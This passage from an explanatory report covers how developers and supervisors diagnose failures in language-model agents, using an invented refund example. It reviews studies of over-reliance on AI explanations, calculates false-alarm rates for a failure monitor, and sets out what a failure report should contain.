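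The same could easily happen with an agent. A developer who reads only "step 3" may open that step, see that A read an official refund policy, and move on. She needs to know that a newer policy existed.

Xin Xia and colleagues later reported more encouraging results in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* (2016). They asked 36 professional programmers to work on 16 real bugs, giving some an accurate ranking of suspicious lines, some a mediocre one and the rest none. Both rankings saved substantial time. An imperfect diagnosis can therefore help someone with the skill to check it. But ordinary programs usually fail the same way each time, which makes checking easier than it is with agents.

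A better procedure may help as much as a better display. Armies use after-action reviews, in which soldiers discuss what they expected to happen in an exercise, what happened and why. Roli Khanna, Margaret Burnett and colleagues tested a version for assessing AI agents in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022). People who followed the review found more of an agent's faults than people who assessed the same agent without it, and a larger share of what they reported was correct. On average, they were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. The agent in that study did not use a language model, but the shop's developer could easily use the procedure. Before reading a judge's verdict, she could write down what each agent should have done with the €20 refund and compare that with the log.

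### When people accept a wrong explanation

Automatic judges still identify the wrong step in many runs, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping people involved in failure attribution. Their involvement protects against errors only if they notice when the judge is wrong, and an explanation can make them less likely to notice.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021), participants classified reviews as positive or negative and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), an experiment with 308 people, found that supporting details in a language model's answers increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect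 answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves.

The effort of checking may explain part of this. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with the help of an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the system's answer much easier than solving the maze alone. For the refund run, an operator can check the two policies side by side, with their dates, in a few seconds, whereas a fluent paragraph about A's poor judgement is hard to check.

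Another remedy is to make people think before they see the answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In one, participants made their own decision first and could then change it. In others, they had to wait for the AI system's suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

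That last result is a problem for interface studies that rely on ratings, because people may find a tool that makes them check its answers less pleasant than one that lets them agree with it. The increase in confidence with DiLLS could be a benefit or a warning sign, depending on whether accuracy also rose. In a study by Gajcin and Dusparic, people who were shown alternative actions for a driving agent became more confident but no more accurate.

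None of these experiments on over-reliance involved diagnosing a language-model agent, and most of the tasks took minutes rather than hours. An experienced developer who can replay a run may be harder to mislead. Still, a diagnostic tool could easily hide the judge's answer until the developer has named a step herself. The extra effort makes sense for a serious incident, but probably not for each of a thousand failures.

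### Rare failures and false alarms

A live supervisor sees the same problem as a series of alarms. Suppose the shop's agents handle 1,000 refunds and 50 go wrong. A monitor catches 60% of those failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other refunds.

| | Failed runs | Good runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| No alarm | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| All runs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

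Only 30 of the 125 alarms, or 24%, are real. If p is the share of runs that fail, s the share of failures that the monitor catches and f the share of good runs that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

As with the activation-based detector, most of the alarms are false because failures are rare.

The monitor is still useful. A developer who reviewed 125 runs at random would expect to find about six failures, compared with 30 among the 125 flagged runs. Reviewing the flagged runs takes about 21 hours at ten minutes each, which may be reasonable for a developer looking for failures to fix. False alarms do much more harm when a supervisor has to hold 95 correct refunds while customers wait, so the two may need different thresholds.

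People also learn to ignore alarms that are often false, as has happened in security teams and hospitals. A supervisor who dismisses every alarm from this monitor is right 76% of the time but misses all 30 failures it caught. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't deal with 67% of them and considered 83% false. They also cite hospital studies in which 85% to 99.4% of alarms were invalid. The opposite danger is complacency, in which an overloaded operator approves whatever the system recommends.

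Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the number of alerts to the operator's workload. On the submarine, their system would estimate workload from conditions such as depth and the number of nearby ships. When workload is high, it would hold back minor alerts, and for serious ones it could show a single suspicious step instead of a full chain of reasoning. It would estimate the risk of attack separately, since a busy moment can also be dangerous. The system would record everything it handled alone, and people would regularly review a sample. Conklin and colleagues ran no experiment, and they say their central assumption, that the environment predicts how well people review alerts, still needs testing.

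The monitor misses 20 failures among the 875 runs without an alarm, and people who check only the alarms won't find them. A random sample of 100 of these runs would contain about two of the failures. That is too few for a precise estimate, but regular samples would show whether the monitor was missing more than the shop had assumed.

An automatic second check could also reduce the supervisor's work. For example, the software could compare each flagged refund with the current policy before alerting anybody. If this removes 80 of the 95 false alarms and none of the real ones, the supervisor receives 45 alarms. Two-thirds of these are real, so she has a reason to take each one seriously.

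### What a usable report contains

A report on the refund run should give the developer enough to check the diagnosis and act on it. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | At step 3, A opened a policy that a newer one had replaced. Both policies and the original search results are attached. |
| Alternatives | A may have copied €40 from the customer's ticket. B also approved the amount without checking it. |
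| Confidence | On earlier failures of these agents, the judge named the right step in 12 of 30 runs. |
| Test | With the current policy, 8 of 10 replays paid €20. With nothing changed, 1 of 10 did. |
| Proposed fix | Delete the old policy, and make the software compare each refund with the current one. |

Including **evidence** in the report has the best experimental support. The studies by Kim, Vasconcelos and their colleagues suggest that sources and easy checks help people reject wrong answers, and AgentStepper's display of changed files may have helped people find bugs. The report should show what A could see at the time, which also makes it easier to judge A's choice without hindsight.

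**Showing alternative diagnoses** has no direct support from the user studies above. The argument for it is that annotators often disagree about the cause, so a single answer gives a false impression of certainty. Two or three alternatives are probably enough, since the developer has to check each one.

The evidence partly supports showing operators the **confidence** of a diagnosis. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020) that showing people an AI system's confidence in each prediction helped them trust it more when it was more likely to be right, but did not by itself improve their decisions. The confidence figure also has to be accurate, and a judge's record on similar runs is better evidence than its self-reported confidence of 90%.

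**A test** can distinguish repairs from reruns that succeed by chance, and ReplayRCA's placebo replays provide good evidence of this. None of the user studies tested whether showing people these results leads them to better repairs, but AGDebugger's users were unsure about their own edits, which suggests that it might.

Most operators ultimately want **a proposed fix**, and ReplayRCA showed that models can often supply one that works. But no study described here shows that people repair more agents when they receive a suggestion. Conklin and colleagues cite a long-term study of security analysts that recommends presenting evidence rather than recommendations. A cautious design would therefore show developers the fix last, after the evidence and the test.

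Each operator needs the same diagnosis in a different form. The supervisor needs one line before step 6, such as "Refund is €40; current policy allows €20", with a link to the policy and buttons to hold or release the payment. The investigator needs the full report, a list of missing records, and a list of any conclusions that rest only on A's written reasoning. If the payment system can't be replayed, the report should state that nobody has tested the suspected cause.
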